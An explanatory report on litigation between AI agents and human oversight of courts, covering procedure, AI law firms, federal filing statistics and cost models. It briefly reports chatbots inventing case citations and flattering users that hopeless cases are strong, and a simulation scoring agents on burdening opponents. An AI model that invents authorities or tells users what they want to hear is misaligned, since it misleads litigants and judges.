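# Human oversight of courts when AI agents litigate against each other at machine speed

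## What would litigation between AI agents look like?

In litigation, one person or company files court papers accusing another of some wrong, the other side replies, and a judge, sometimes with a jury, decides who is right. Until recently people wrote all of those papers, and the time this took put a rough limit on how many a court received. AI systems can now draft them far faster. An AI agent also pursues a goal over many steps and takes actions, such as filing a document, without a person directing each one. In litigation between AI agents, agents would act for both sides at machine speed, meaning as fast as computing and court deadlines allow. This is still mostly a projection, though parts of it already exist.

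### A small claim from start to finish

Suppose a caterer says a hotel owes her $9,000 for a banquet, and the hotel says the food came late. A claim this small would normally go to a state court, because federal courts hear contract disputes between residents of different states only above $75,000. State procedure has broadly the same outline as federal procedure, which the federal judiciary, U.S. Courts, describes in a guide for journalists.

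The caterer or her lawyer writes a complaint. According to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*, it has to describe the harm, explain how the hotel caused it, show that the court has power over the case and ask for a remedy. She files the complaint, which becomes the first entry on the docket, the court's running list of events in the case. She also has to deliver a copy to the hotel. No judge has decided anything yet. If the hotel ignores the complaint, she can ask for a default judgment, which a court enters against a party who did not respond, usually without examining who was right.

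The hotel generally has 21 days to answer the complaint. It can also file a motion, which is a request that the judge order something. The obvious one here is a motion to dismiss, which could argue that the court lacks jurisdiction or that the complaint describes nothing the law would remedy. A judge then has to read the papers and decide. If the judge thinks they contain enough to settle the motion, there may be no hearing, and reading them is then the only way the judge hears the parties before ruling.

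Next the judge meets both sides and sets a schedule for discovery, in which each can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. The parties read most of this material, and the judge sees little of it unless they file more motions disputing what one of them must hand over. After discovery, either side may ask for summary judgment, arguing that no disputed fact needs a trial and that the law clearly favors its side. The two sides typically file three papers on this request: the motion, the opponent's response and a reply. If the judge grants the motion in full, the case is over.

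Otherwise the case goes to trial, before a jury if either side asks for one, or before a judge alone if both waive it. The jury or judge decides whether the caterer's version is more likely true than not. The vast majority of disputes end before trial, with a judge's ruling or a settlement that the parties write themselves.

The losing party can appeal by asking a higher court to correct the decision. It files a brief explaining what it thinks the court got wrong, the winner responds, and the appeal judges read both briefs alongside the lower court's record. Their decision is usually final. Parties take ten percent or fewer of federal appeal decisions to the Supreme Court, according to U.S. Courts, and the justices hear argument in fewer than 100 cases a year.

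### The parties argue and the judge chooses

At each of these steps, the judge relies on what the parties present. Lawyers call this the adversarial system. Each side supplies the arguments and evidence that help it, and a neutral judge chooses between them. In an inquisitorial system, the judge does more of the investigating.

American courts take the division of labor between judges and the parties seriously. In *Clark v. Sweeney* (2025), a man convicted of murder by a Maryland jury argued that his lawyer should have questioned the whole jury after one juror visited the crime scene. An appeals court ordered a new trial on a much broader ground that he had never raised. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, writing that courts "call balls and strikes" and "don't get a turn at bat". Six months later, in *Margolin v. NAIJ* (2026), it reversed the same appeals court for reopening a question about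 federal employment law that both parties had treated as settled.

A judge under this rule depends heavily on the filings, because whoever writes them largely sets the questions. The system also relies on each side to catch the other's mistakes, and a recent fee dispute between a lawyer and the city of Aberdeen, Mississippi, suggests how that can fail. Attorneys on both sides had used generative AI and had not removed the authorities it invented. The warning came from the federal judge, Sharion Aycock, who told both sides in December 2025 of "serious concerns" that their memoranda cited fictitious authorities, according to the Mississippi Free Press' *AI hallucinations prompt Mississippi judge to boot all lawyers from case*. Her order of June 8, 2026 called this "an unusual scenario", as quoted in the ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors*.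 She cancelled the trial, removed all four lawyers, fined each between $1,000 and $3,500 and barred two of them from the court for two years, as 404 Media's *Judge Learns Lawyers on Both Sides of Case Used AI, Cancels Trial* recounts. Human lawyers were responsible for the filings, so this was not a contest between agents, but it is about as close as a reported case has come.

### Four degrees of automation

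"AI litigation" covers arrangements that differ a great deal in how much a person still reads. It helps to separate four:

1. AI as a drafting aid, where a person runs the case and uses software to write parts of it.
2. Automated claims, where software produces the documents from start to finish and a person approves or signs them.
3. A supervised agent, which runs the case while a person watches over it.
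4. Agents on both sides, with no person reading in between.

Litigants and lawyers already commonly use AI to help draft legal documents. Bloomberg Law's *Do-It-Yourself Lawsuits Aided by AI Are Clogging US Courts* (2026) reports that Amr Abouelmagd, who had no lawyer, used ChatGPT to help write many motions and objections in a child-custody case that went from a Brooklyn federal court to the Supreme Court, where he won a ruling in December 2025. Conclusive Legal, an English firm that opened in November 2026, treats its AI as a junior lawyer who writes first drafts. Its founder told Legal Futures, in *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval* (2026), that a solicitor checks everything before it leaves the firm. The founder also described a test in which the system found 151 of 152 issues planted in a document.

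The best-known example of automated claims is Garfield AI, also English, which helps small businesses recover debts of up to £10,000. Users upload invoices and contracts, and the software writes the letters and court documents and guides them through each stage. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates law firms in England and Wales, authorized it in May 2025 as the first purely AI-based firm. But the SRA says Garfield "is not autonomous". Under the conditions of its authorization, it takes a step only when the client has approved it, and it may not propose case law, which language models are prone to invent. Named solicitors are accountable for everything the system produces.

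Garfield's first win at trial came in 2026. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance human-resources consultant, claimed about £7,000 from a hospitality business. Garfield's software wrote the letter before claim and the particulars of claim, answered the defense and a counterclaim, drafted the court's directions questionnaire and four witness statements, and assembled the trial bundle, according to Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*. Shortly before trial, Garfield instructed a human barrister, Dominic Li, to argue the case. The other side had a conventional law firm throughout, according to Solicitors Journal's *AI lawyer achieves historic court win*. After three hours at Wandsworth County Court on May 14, the judge awarded Taquidir the full sum and dismissed the counterclaim. Garfield said she had spent around £400, according to Solicitor News' *SRA-regulated AI law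 firm wins first court case*.

It is hard to tell how much the software contributed to the win. The Law Gazette noted that the court has not published its judgment, so most of the detail comes from the firm and its barrister. Garfield's founder, Philip Young, says the judge must have known about the AI, because its name appeared throughout the papers, but made no comment. Young takes the silence as a compliment, though it could be read in other ways. A human argued the case before a human judge. Li said it depended on the existence and terms of an oral agreement, the sort of question on which a judge has to weigh the witnesses.

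Supervised agents are only beginning to appear. They differ from drafting tools partly in their technical design. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents in Law*, point out that a language model by itself tends to lose consistency over long, multi-stage work. An agent adds planning, which breaks a case into smaller tasks; memory, which keeps track of the facts and earlier positions; and tools, such as a connection to a database of statutes and decisions. Their survey treats a human as the final arbiter. On December 2, 2026, Hilborne (2026), in *European AI-first law firm aims to become English ABS*, reported on a European firm whose agents do most of the preparation for its legal work and which plans to apply for an English license next year. The firm's plans indicate where the market is heading, but they are not yet evidence of an agent running a contested case. In practice, if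 the supervisor approves filings without reading them, a judge looking at the docket cannot tell a supervised agent from an unsupervised one.

In the published work, litigation between AI agents with no human reading their exchanges exists only in simulation. In Badhe's *LegalSim* (2025), software plaintiffs and defendants choose procedural moves, a rule engine checks that each move is legal, and a simulated judge grants motions and imposes costs or sanctions with set probabilities. The agents are scored on driving up the opponent's costs, creating deadline pressure and pressing for settlement on weak claims while staying within the rules, rather than on winning. A simulation scored this way can reveal tactics that the rules permit, but not how often real litigants would use them.

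### Why speed turns into volume

AI has mostly not made cases move faster. In *AI Speeds Up Litigation Tasks But Not Overall Pace Of Cases* (Karp, 2026), litigators said that AI gets them to a first draft or an organized set of documents sooner, but that they then spend more time checking for errors. The case itself moves "on the schedule the court sets", as the patent litigator Adam Shartzer put it. A hotel sued by a caterer still has 21 days to file its answer, even if its software can write one in four minutes. If the hotel files on the first day, the caterer gains only an earlier place in the judge's queue.

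The saved time will probably go into more cases, more motions in each case, and longer papers. As a hypothetical example, a lawyer who needs ten hours to write a motion and works fifty hours a week can write fifteen in those 21 days. Software that needs ten minutes per motion and runs around the clock can write about 3,000. No sensible litigant would file them all, but drafting time no longer limits how many they can file. Each motion also invites a response and then a reply, so if the agents on both sides contest everything, a hundred motions put three hundred papers in front of the judge.

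The Garfield case shows how AI can widen access to justice while adding to the number of cases. Young said that without the software "this case would not have existed", because Taquidir, a freelancer, could not afford lawyers. She got her money, and the county court held a three-hour hearing that it would not otherwise have held. Users have started more than 600 claims on the platform. Extra motions can also be abusive. Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* reports that in a California federal case about single-character internet addresses, the law firm Arnold & Porter asked for more than $210,000 for the time it had spent looking up invented citations and responding to bad-faith litigation that included duplicative motions. The litigant presumably put much less effort into drafting the filings than the firm put into reading them.

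Faster drafting may well make cases slower. Karp reports that lawyers expect delays if AI-assisted suits overwhelm the courts, and American federal courts have already seen a rise in cases from people without lawyers. Courts could shorten their deadlines where software acts for both sides, but the parties would then wait for the judge instead.

Speed alone does matter in a few situations, most clearly emergency orders. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order, which forbids some act for up to 14 days, before the other side knows about the lawsuit. An agent monitoring a rival could prepare a complete application within minutes of spotting something, and the judge would have to rule on it with no opponent there to point out what was wrong with it. The next stage, a preliminary injunction, requires notice, and an opponent with equally fast software could then reply almost at once.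 A few hours also matter during a trial, where lawyers already use AI to search each day's transcript for material they need. Suing first can also be an advantage where the plaintiff has some choice of court.

### What human oversight could mean

"A human should oversee the case" can mean that a person reads the papers, as when the judge in the caterer's dispute goes through the motion, the response and the reply before ruling. It can also mean that a person makes the decision, regardless of what they have read, or that a person can correct the decision later, as appeal judges do when they reverse a ruling.

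Courts have usually kept the three together, so few people needed to say which one mattered. Software can separate them. A judge might decide every motion from a machine's summary without opening the filings. A court might let software decide small claims and keep human judges for appeals, which would preserve correction but give up the other two. This would put a heavy burden on the loser, who would have to notice the error, afford the appeal, and find something in the record that a human judge can follow.

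## How much court work do machines already generate?

Courts do not record whether software wrote a document, so researchers have to estimate the share of documents written by AI indirectly. They compare the number of cases and docket entries before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, or they test the wording of complaints for signs of AI. Most of the evidence comes from American federal courts, which publish unusually full records. Most of it also concerns self-represented ("pro se") litigants, who conduct a case without a lawyer.

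### More people are suing without a lawyer

For almost two decades, about 11% of federal civil cases had a self-represented party, but the share began to climb in fiscal year 2024 (October 2023 to September 2024). *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) draws these figures from records of more than 4.5 million cases. It excludes prisoners' petitions, which follow different rules, and mass litigation over defective products, which can put thousands of near-identical cases into one court at once.

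| Fiscal year | Self-represented cases | Share of civil cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022, yearly average | 23,210 | about 11% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

The number of cases in which every party had a lawyer stayed roughly level over the same years. Some people may have replaced their lawyers with a chatbot, but if so, other represented cases took their place.

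Nearly all of the growth came from plaintiffs. Cases with a self-represented plaintiff roughly doubled, from an average of 19,705 a year in 2015–2022 to 39,167 in 2025, while those with a self-represented defendant fell from 4,650 to 3,896. Plaintiffs, unlike defendants, choose whether to bring a case, so they can respond when suing becomes easier. The growth was also widespread. In all but six states, the 2025 figure exceeded the highest annual figure between 2005 and 2022.

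The rise in self-representation was much less even across types of case. Shah and Levy sorted 86 categories by how often people had represented themselves before AI was available. The self-represented share rose steeply in the "simple" half, which includes civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination, but barely changed in the "complex" half, which includes patents and product liability. A civil-rights complaint is largely an account of events in the right order, and a chatbot can help a great deal with that. A patent case also needs expert witnesses and long discovery, so writing a good complaint is only a small part of the plaintiff's work.

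Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found much the same rise in about 2.8 million filings since fiscal 2008. Self-represented plaintiffs brought 11.33% of the cases filed before ChatGPT's release and 16.94% of those filed after it, and their share reached 22.3% by the last quarter of fiscal 2025. The share grew by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year before the release and by about three points a year afterwards. It did not clearly jump at the release itself, which is consistent with people taking up the new tools gradually. But both studies use the same federal database, so their agreement mostly confirms the counts and provides little further evidence about the cause.

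### More entries in each case

To check whether work per case had risen along with the number of cases, Shah and Levy matched their cases to 46 million docket entries from the 54 of 94 federal districts that publish complete feeds. They counted only entries from the first 180 days of each case, so that a case from 2025 had as long to accumulate entries as one from 2017.

The average number of early docket entries per self-represented case rose from 16.9 before AI to 23.3 in the second quarter of 2025, an increase of 38%. The total across all such cases in a typical court rose 158%. If each case produces 1.38 times as many entries and the total is 2.58 times as large, the number of cases must be about 1.87 times what it was. Most of the increase therefore comes from additional cases, and the rest from more entries per case. The 158% figure covers only that quarter, the latest in the data.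 The average increase since late 2022 was 64%.

Cases in which no party was self-represented also got busier, rising 23% from 18.2 entries to 22.5. This is the closest thing in the federal data to a sign of AI on both sides of a dispute. Shah and Levy suggest that lawyers are using the same technology to write more, and they worry about an arms race in which each side's filings prompt more from the other. Their numbers are consistent with that, but a count of entries can't be used to tell which side started it or whether software wrote any particular filing.

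Docket entries are also a rough measure of work. They include the judge's own orders and notices of hearings, so part of the increase comes from the court rather than the parties. A two-line request for more time and a ninety-page motion each count as one entry. Shah told Law360 that the cases may also have more pages (*AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*), but entry counts don't measure length.

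So far, courts have kept pace in how quickly they resolve cases. The proportion of self-represented cases that end within 180 days is about the same as before the pandemic. Judges and their staff may be working harder, or they may be spending less time on each filing. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, but the difference matters a good deal for whether people are still reading the filings.

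### How many complaints did AI help to write?

Shah and Levy also drew 200 random federal complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026 and ran all 1,600 through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether a text came from AI. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. The share flagged then rose from 1% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026.

The 18% figure comes from only 36 of 200 complaints, so the true rate in the sampled archive could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 24%. The archive consists of documents uploaded by users of a browser extension, who are mostly lawyers, journalists and researchers, so it contains few complaints from people who represent themselves. If those people use AI more than lawyers do, as seems likely, 18% is too low for the courts as a whole.

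Cohen-Sasson built a simpler measure that anyone can inspect and applied it to 12,842 self-represented complaints, mostly from the categories where self-representation had grown fastest. It scores each complaint on three features associated with AI prose: sentences of unusually even length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. It flags complaints that rank, on average across the three, above about three-quarters of the others. Because some people already wrote this way before ChatGPT, the study looks at how much the flagged share has risen since then. The increase was 13.9 percentage points among free-form complaints and 4.3 points among those on the courts' standard forms, which leave less room for a chatbot's style.

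All of this depends on detectors working on legal prose, and there is good reason to doubt that they do without adjustment. Lawyers use a narrow vocabulary and repeat standard passages, which gives a detector less evidence to work with. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a study of complaints in four state courts that Stanford University researchers published in November 2026. In that study, one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara County complaints, depending on its settings.

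To solve this, the team looked for documents that AI had certainly helped write. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a database of cases in which judges caught parties citing decisions that do not exist, and people rarely invent such citations without AI. According to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026), the team used nearly 1,000 of these filings. They then estimated how many new complaints looked more like these filings than like complaints written before ChatGPT existed.

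With this calibration, the share of examined Santa Clara complaints that showed signs of AI rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) gives a similar figure for San Francisco and notes that the count excludes debt-collection cases. Among self-represented people in Santa Clara, the share rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, while for complaints by lawyers it was about a third.

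These are probably the best figures available for any state court, and state courts hear nearly all American cases. But the reference documents come from people careless enough to get caught. Someone who checks the citations and rewrites the chatbot's draft may leave fewer traces, which would make the estimate too low. Santa Clara County is also in Silicon Valley, so its residents may well have started using AI sooner than people elsewhere. The upward trend is more reliable than any particular estimate, because each study used the same method on old and new papers.

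A flag also shows little about how much of the work the software did. Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, approached about 80 lawyers and legal organizations about suing four universities that had rejected his son. None took the cases, so he and his son drafted the complaints with AI, and Zhong has since partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the suits. Zhong told Law360 that AI also finds the relevant parts of long briefs and precedents and identifies errors in the other side's filings. A detector would presumably give the same result for the family's complaints as for complaints that someone generated from a single sentence and never read. None of these studies can identify an AI agent, and nothing in them suggests that agents are filing a measurable share of cases.

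Charlotin's count gives a minimum for careless use of AI, because it includes only errors that somebody noticed and a judge acted on. By April 2026 it included more than 1,200 cases worldwide in which courts had penalized someone for AI errors, about 800 of them in the United States, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026).

### AI-drafted complaints do no better in court

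AI makes a complaint look more professional. Cohen-Sasson found a median of 6.0 citations to cases and statutes per thousand words in flagged complaints, compared with 4.4 in unflagged ones from the same years. But judges dismissed flagged complaints more often, in 61.1% of finished cases compared with 53.6% for unflagged ones. Flagged cases also ended earlier, with 47.8% over before the defendant had answered, compared with 39.0% of the rest.

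Plaintiffs did not win more often in flagged cases. They won 6.4% of judgments in those cases and 8.4% in unflagged ones, but the first percentage comes from only 47 judgments, about three of them wins, so one or two more wins would have reversed the order. The gap in dismissals is based on about 2,300 finished cases and is much less likely to be due to chance, although many recent cases are still pending and could change it.

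A better-looking complaint may do worse because federal judges ask whether the facts in it make the claim plausible, and a chatbot, which did not witness the events, can supply case law more easily than facts. Cohen-Sasson also suggests that the work of drafting used to deter some people from bringing weak claims. A chatbot removes that work, and since chatbots tend to agree with their users, it may also tell a person with a hopeless case that it is a strong one. The study cannot show which of these explanations matters most. It compares people who visibly used AI with people who did not, and the first group may have brought weaker cases.

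Shah and Levy found little change in outcomes overall. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, dismissals rose from about 60% to 63% and settlements from 20% to 23%, while losses fell from 19% to 13% and outright wins stayed under 1%. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* describes the drop in losses as a possible improvement that deserves more attention. At most half of that six-point drop can be an improvement, because three points shifted to dismissals, which paid the plaintiff nothing, and three to settlements, which may have paid something.

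Percentages also understate the benefit. Settlements in these cases more than doubled, from roughly 390 to over 900 a quarter, because many more people were suing. Judicial dismissals also doubled, from roughly 1,200 to over 2,500. A court cannot tell the cases that will settle from those it will dismiss without reading the papers, so to keep the first group it has to work through the second.

### Did AI cause the increase?

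Shah and Levy call their evidence descriptive. Everyone with an internet connection got access to ChatGPT at the same time, so they have no comparison group and can show only that a long-stable series suddenly changed. They are less careful in their conclusion, where they call the increase "technology-driven".

The Georgetown response objects to that step. Its main argument is that people also go to court without lawyers when they are short of money or when the government stops protecting them, and that both happened in these years. The response makes one important error, describing the 1,600 sampled complaints as self-represented filings when the sample included lawyers' work, but its main argument doesn't depend on this.

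Economic hardship may have contributed to the rise in self-represented cases, for instance where someone lost a job and sued the former employer alone, but it does not look like the main cause. Household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, with more lower-income borrowers falling behind. Borrowers who are sued and cannot afford lawyers become self-represented defendants, but the number of those defendants in federal court went down. Cohen-Sasson also found that the share of self-represented cases with a fee waiver, which lets plaintiffs who cannot pay the federal filing fee file without paying it up front, fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. The number of cases with waivers still rose because so many more people filed.

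The response also points to an earlier rise that involved no chatbots. It interprets Shah and Levy's data as showing that self-represented filings grew 42% between 2008 and 2012 and that their share went from 10% to 14%. *Law360*, however, cites official figures for a rise of nearly 13% from 2007 to 2013. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026), which covers the 89 main federal districts, puts the share between 9.5% and 12.1% in every year from 2005 to 2022. The counts probably differ because they leave out different courts and cases. Even a 42% rise is well short of the one that followed ChatGPT, when the yearly number rose 79% above its old average.

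The retreat of federal enforcement is harder to dismiss. By October 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders, had dropped or scaled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had frozen new lawsuits. People those agencies would once have helped may now be suing for themselves in civil-rights and consumer cases, where self-representation has grown. The retreat might explain part of the jump of 10,000 cases in 2025, but it cannot explain how the rise began, because the self-represented share had already risen by three points in fiscal 2024, which ended almost four months before the new administration took office.

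The contrast between simple and complex cases is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the number of self-represented plaintiffs doubled in every category for some reason unrelated to AI. The self-represented share would rise by some 16 points in civil rights, where it was already about half, but by only about three points in patents, where it was 3%. The same doubling would therefore look like a sharp rise in "simple" cases and little change in "complex" ones. This does not explain the whole contrast, since Cohen-Sasson found that the share in intellectual property rose by just 0.14 points, much less than a doubling would produce.

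A comparison group that sues in the same courts but cannot easily use AI would settle the matter. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* comes closest by using prisoners. It tracks the gap between the self-represented shares inside and outside prison, so anything affecting all federal litigants cancels out. Its simplest before-and-after estimate is a rise of 4.2 percentage points, an average over one year with no effect and two years of growing effect. The comparison makes a change in the courts themselves an unlikely explanation. It is less helpful against the Georgetown argument, because prisoners were also largely sheltered from credit-card debt and the retreat of consumer protection. Most prisoners also already filed without lawyers, so their share had little room to rise.

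Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts, which supports the state court systems, put the open question to *Law360*: "Is AI driving litigation that otherwise would not have come to court?" Cohen-Sasson proposes asking people directly, through surveys, interviews and reports from court clerks. An experiment would give stronger evidence. A court's self-help center could offer a drafting tool to a randomly chosen half of its visitors, then count how many in each half sue. Since the other half would by now have chatbots on their phones, the experiment would measure the effect of a better tool, not the effect of AI since 2022.

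AI is probably driving the rise in court filings to a substantial but unknown extent. The timing of the rise and its concentration among plaintiffs both fit this explanation, and each rival explanation accounts for only part of the pattern. Raw totals are a poor guide to AI's share, however, because they also include filings with other causes. In December 2026, the chief magistrate judge of Colorado's federal court predicted that civil filings there would double to 7,000 for the year, according to Focal News' *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026). The reasons included both AI-assisted lawsuits and a wave of petitions from people in immigration detention.

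### Disputes with software on both sides

The American figures mostly describe individuals using chatbots. In some mass disputes, companies have automated much more of the work on both sides. As far as the published accounts show, none of the examples below involves an AI agent. The software follows a procedure that people designed and does not choose its own next step.

Brazil's courts were overloaded long before generative AI. Depieri and Meier's *Artificial Intelligence In Brazilian Courts* reports that they took in more than 15 million new cases in the first half of 2025 and had around 79 million pending. Baltazar's *The AI Arms Race in the Courts* (2026) cites official statistics showing that each Brazilian judge receives 8.4 times as many new cases as a European judge. Small-claims courts are cheap to use, and electronic filing lets a claimant sue from anywhere in the country.

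Airlines are the standard example. Baltazar describes a passenger whose flight lands three hours late and who, before collecting any luggage, gets a phone message from a platform offering several hundred reais for the right to compensation. If the passenger accepts, software turns the ticket data into a claim within minutes, and the platform files it. The passenger, already paid, has no further interest in the case. A study by the Brazilian airlines' association found that one in 362 Brazilian passengers went to court, about twenty times the rate among foreign passengers on the same carriers (one in 7,432). Baltazar also writes that Brazil accounts for 95% of the world's lawsuits against airlines, but gives no source, so the figure is best treated as an unverified industry claim.

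The companies respond with their own software, which searches the whole batch of claims for patterns rather than arguing with each one. It looks for signs such as one lawyer filing dozens of cases a day, near-identical stories, or claimants who live far from the court. In one typical example, a company found that a single lawyer had brought many claims in almost the same words. By challenging the whole batch, companies have in some cases cut what they paid to about 1% of the amount originally at stake.

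Baltazar writes for a publisher of lawyer rankings and draws on interviews with law firms and corporate legal departments, so this is largely the defendants' view. Identical wording can be a sign of abuse, and Brazilian courts have penalized some of these filers, but it can also be innocent. If 150 passengers were on the same late flight, they have the same claim, and software used honestly would describe it in the same words each time. A judge who has only the airline's chart of suspicious similarities still has to read some of the files to find out whether the claims are abusive.

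Flight-delay claims in Germany show that this kind of litigation does not need generative AI. European Union law sets the compensation for a long delay at €250, €400 or €600, depending mainly on the distance. A program can work out most of a claim from the flight number and arrival time, and firms such as Flightright built a business on this years before ChatGPT, taking a share of what they collect. Airlines can often answer from a template too, because their main defense is that something extraordinary, such as a storm, caused the delay, and the same weather report applies to every passenger on board.

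The diesel cases involved more money and much longer papers. After Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had used software in its cars to cheat emissions tests, tens of thousands of German owners sued individually over nearly the same facts. The cases differed mostly in the car's model, price and mileage, from which the court calculated how much to deduct for the owner's use of the car. Law firms on both sides assembled long briefs from standard blocks of text, and judges had to search them for the few paragraphs about the car in question. Germany's Federal Court of Justice did not decide the central question of Volkswagen's liability until May 2020. By then the number of claims had led German courts to consider sorting software of their own.

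The fee dispute in Aberdeen, Mississippi, in which lawyers on both sides filed invented citations, is at the other end of the scale, because it was a single case and the lawyers used AI only as a drafting aid. Rob Freund, a lawyer who follows such incidents, overstated the AI's role when he joked, in a remark reported by 404 Media, that the two clients "basically were paying for ChatGPT" to argue with itself. Each lawyer chose to file what the AI had written, and Judge Aycock blamed that choice, calling the case a "prime example of the risk associated with serving as a rubber-stamp".

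### Debt collection, where only one side is automated

American debt collection is probably a bigger source of machine-assisted court work than any of these, but the two sides are not equally equipped. A few large companies bring many of the cases, often over small sums. They hold account data in bulk, and the complaint hardly varies from one debtor to the next. The National Center for State Courts' *GenAI revolutionizing court filings* relays a warning by the writer Keith Porcaro that generative AI will let collectors file such cases in large numbers, because most of them end in default judgments.

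When a debtor defaults by not responding to a lawsuit, nobody tells the judge that the debt is too old to collect or that the company is suing the wrong person. In a Brazilian airline case, the opponent at least has a reason to look for errors. A default case produces a complaint, proof of delivery, and a request for judgment. A court could receive thousands of these cases without any rise in entries per case, the measure that increased so much in federal court.

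It is unclear how much of this work AI now writes. New civil cases in state courts rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, mainly because of contract disputes, a category that normally includes consumer debt. Diane Robinson, a researcher at the National Center, told Law360 that court administrators do not know for certain whether generative AI is responsible for the increase (*More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*). Much of the increase came within a year or so of ChatGPT's release, which is early for a new technology to have such a large effect, and debt collectors had form letters and databases well before then.

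Georgetown Law's strongest complaint is that research on self-represented litigants treats poor people as the burden and overlooks the companies that file in bulk. The available measurements partly support this. Shah and Levy studied federal courts, which seldom hear ordinary debt cases, and the Stanford figures of more than a third exclude debt collection. Machines may therefore be generating the most court work in debt cases, which researchers have measured least and which defendants are least likely to answer.

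## What happens when both sides can file at almost no cost?

When a debtor ignores a lawsuit, the collector has no reason to have its software write anything more. If the debtor had equally good software, the debtor would use it to answer the complaint, the collector would use its own to reply, and each side would want better papers than the other's. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* that for this reason cheaper legal work will not by itself make lawsuits cheaper.

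### Why cheaper work may not mean cheaper lawsuits

The argument depends on the difference between what lawyers produce, which is motions and briefs, and what clients want, which is to win or to settle on good terms. A client's chance of doing either depends partly on how their papers compare with the opponent's. If AI lets the hotel's lawyers write twice as much in a week, the hotel gains an advantage over the caterer until she gets the same software. Both sides then have to produce twice as much to keep the positions they started with, and lawyers who bill by the hour have little reason to object.

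Better filings on both sides could help the judge reach the right answer, but Curl and colleagues are unsure that this benefit outweighs the harm of overwhelming judges. They also point out that some legal work isn't really meant to persuade a judge. Other things being equal, the party with higher costs settles on worse terms, so a litigant can gain by making the case expensive for the other side.

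Some writers see an arms race in contracts as well as in litigation. Merger agreements grew from 35 single-spaced pages in 1996 to 88 in 2016, which these writers attribute to lawyers on each side trying to outmaneuver the other. But John Coates, the law professor who measured the growth, thinks the extra pages were a useful response to new legal risks. Longer documents alone therefore don't show an arms race.

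### What happened when documents went digital

The essay's main historical evidence comes from discovery, which lets each side run up the other's costs. A lawyer can write a broad request for documents in minutes. The other side then has to search its records, pick out what is relevant and hold back anything privileged. It can retaliate by handing over far more documents than anyone needs, with any damaging ones buried among them. Curl and colleagues note that Judge Frank Easterbrook compared discovery to "nuclear war" in 1989, and that one party printed its documents on dark red, foul-smelling paper to make them unpleasant to review.

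Digital records could have made discovery cheaper because lawyers can search them quickly, but they also gave lawyers far more to search. Curl and colleagues conclude that costs stayed high. They cite an estimate that discovery accounts for a third to a half of litigation costs when parties use it. They also report that large companies' average litigation costs rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008, and that parties produced over a thousand pages in discovery for every page shown at trial.

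The last two figures come from Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Litigation Cost Survey of Major Companies* (2010), and they are weaker evidence than they seem. Lawyers for Civil Justice and two other business groups designed the survey while campaigning for tighter limits on discovery, and just under 20% of the Fortune 200 answered. Curl and colleagues describe the dollar figures as costs in cases with more than $250,000 in legal fees, but the survey used that threshold for other questions. The $115 million is a company's total yearly bill for outside litigation, so it would rise with the number of cases even if each case cost the same. The thousand-to-one ratio doesn't prove waste either, because lawyers also use documents to question witnesses and decide whether to settle, and most of those documents never become trial exhibits.

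The broader *National, Case-Based Civil Rules Survey* (Lee and Willging, 2009) is much less alarming. It questioned lawyers in federal cases that had closed in late 2008, and about 47% responded. The median cost was $15,000 for plaintiffs, with 20% going to discovery, and $20,000 for defendants, with 27% going to discovery. Most lawyers said discovery costs had no effect on the likelihood of settlement. But one case in twenty cost a side about $300,000 or more. Both surveys could therefore be right, since discovery may be cheap in most cases and extremely expensive in a few, which disproportionately involve very large companies.

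Neither survey compares similar cases from before and after companies went digital, and Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence does not support firm causal claims. The evidence is also old. The Duke Law-Bolch Judicial Institute's *National Case-Based Survey of Counsel Regarding Discovery, Electronic Discovery, Litigation Practices* (2019) tried to repeat the federal study, but only 91 lawyers responded, too few to support conclusions. Software that sorts documents by likely relevance has spread since 2009 and may have lowered costs. It could also give lawyers new ways to game the process. *Gamesmanship in Modern Discovery Tech* (Guha, Henderson and Zambrano, 2023) finds this concern among commentators. The history suggests that a large drop in search costs did not make big lawsuits visibly cheaper, but it can't show that an arms race was the reason.

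### A simple model of the contest

Economists have a standard model for contests like this, and its simplest version takes only a few lines. Two sides are fighting over a prize worth V. One files x pages, the other files y, and each page costs c. Suppose that a side's chance of winning equals its share of all the pages filed. The first side then expects to gain

V · x/(x + y) − c · x

It should keep adding pages until the next one brings in exactly what it costs. An extra page raises its chance of winning by y/(x + y)², so it stops when

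V · y/(x + y)² = c

The other side faces the same calculation, so both file the same number of pages. Setting y equal to x turns the condition into V/(4x) = c, which gives

x = V/(4c)

Each side spends c times that amount, or V/4, and together they spend V/2. The cost of a page has dropped out of the spending but not out of the number of pages. For a dispute over $100,000, the results are:

| Cost per page | Pages from each side | Spending by each side | Chance of winning |
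|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 250 | $25,000 | 50% |
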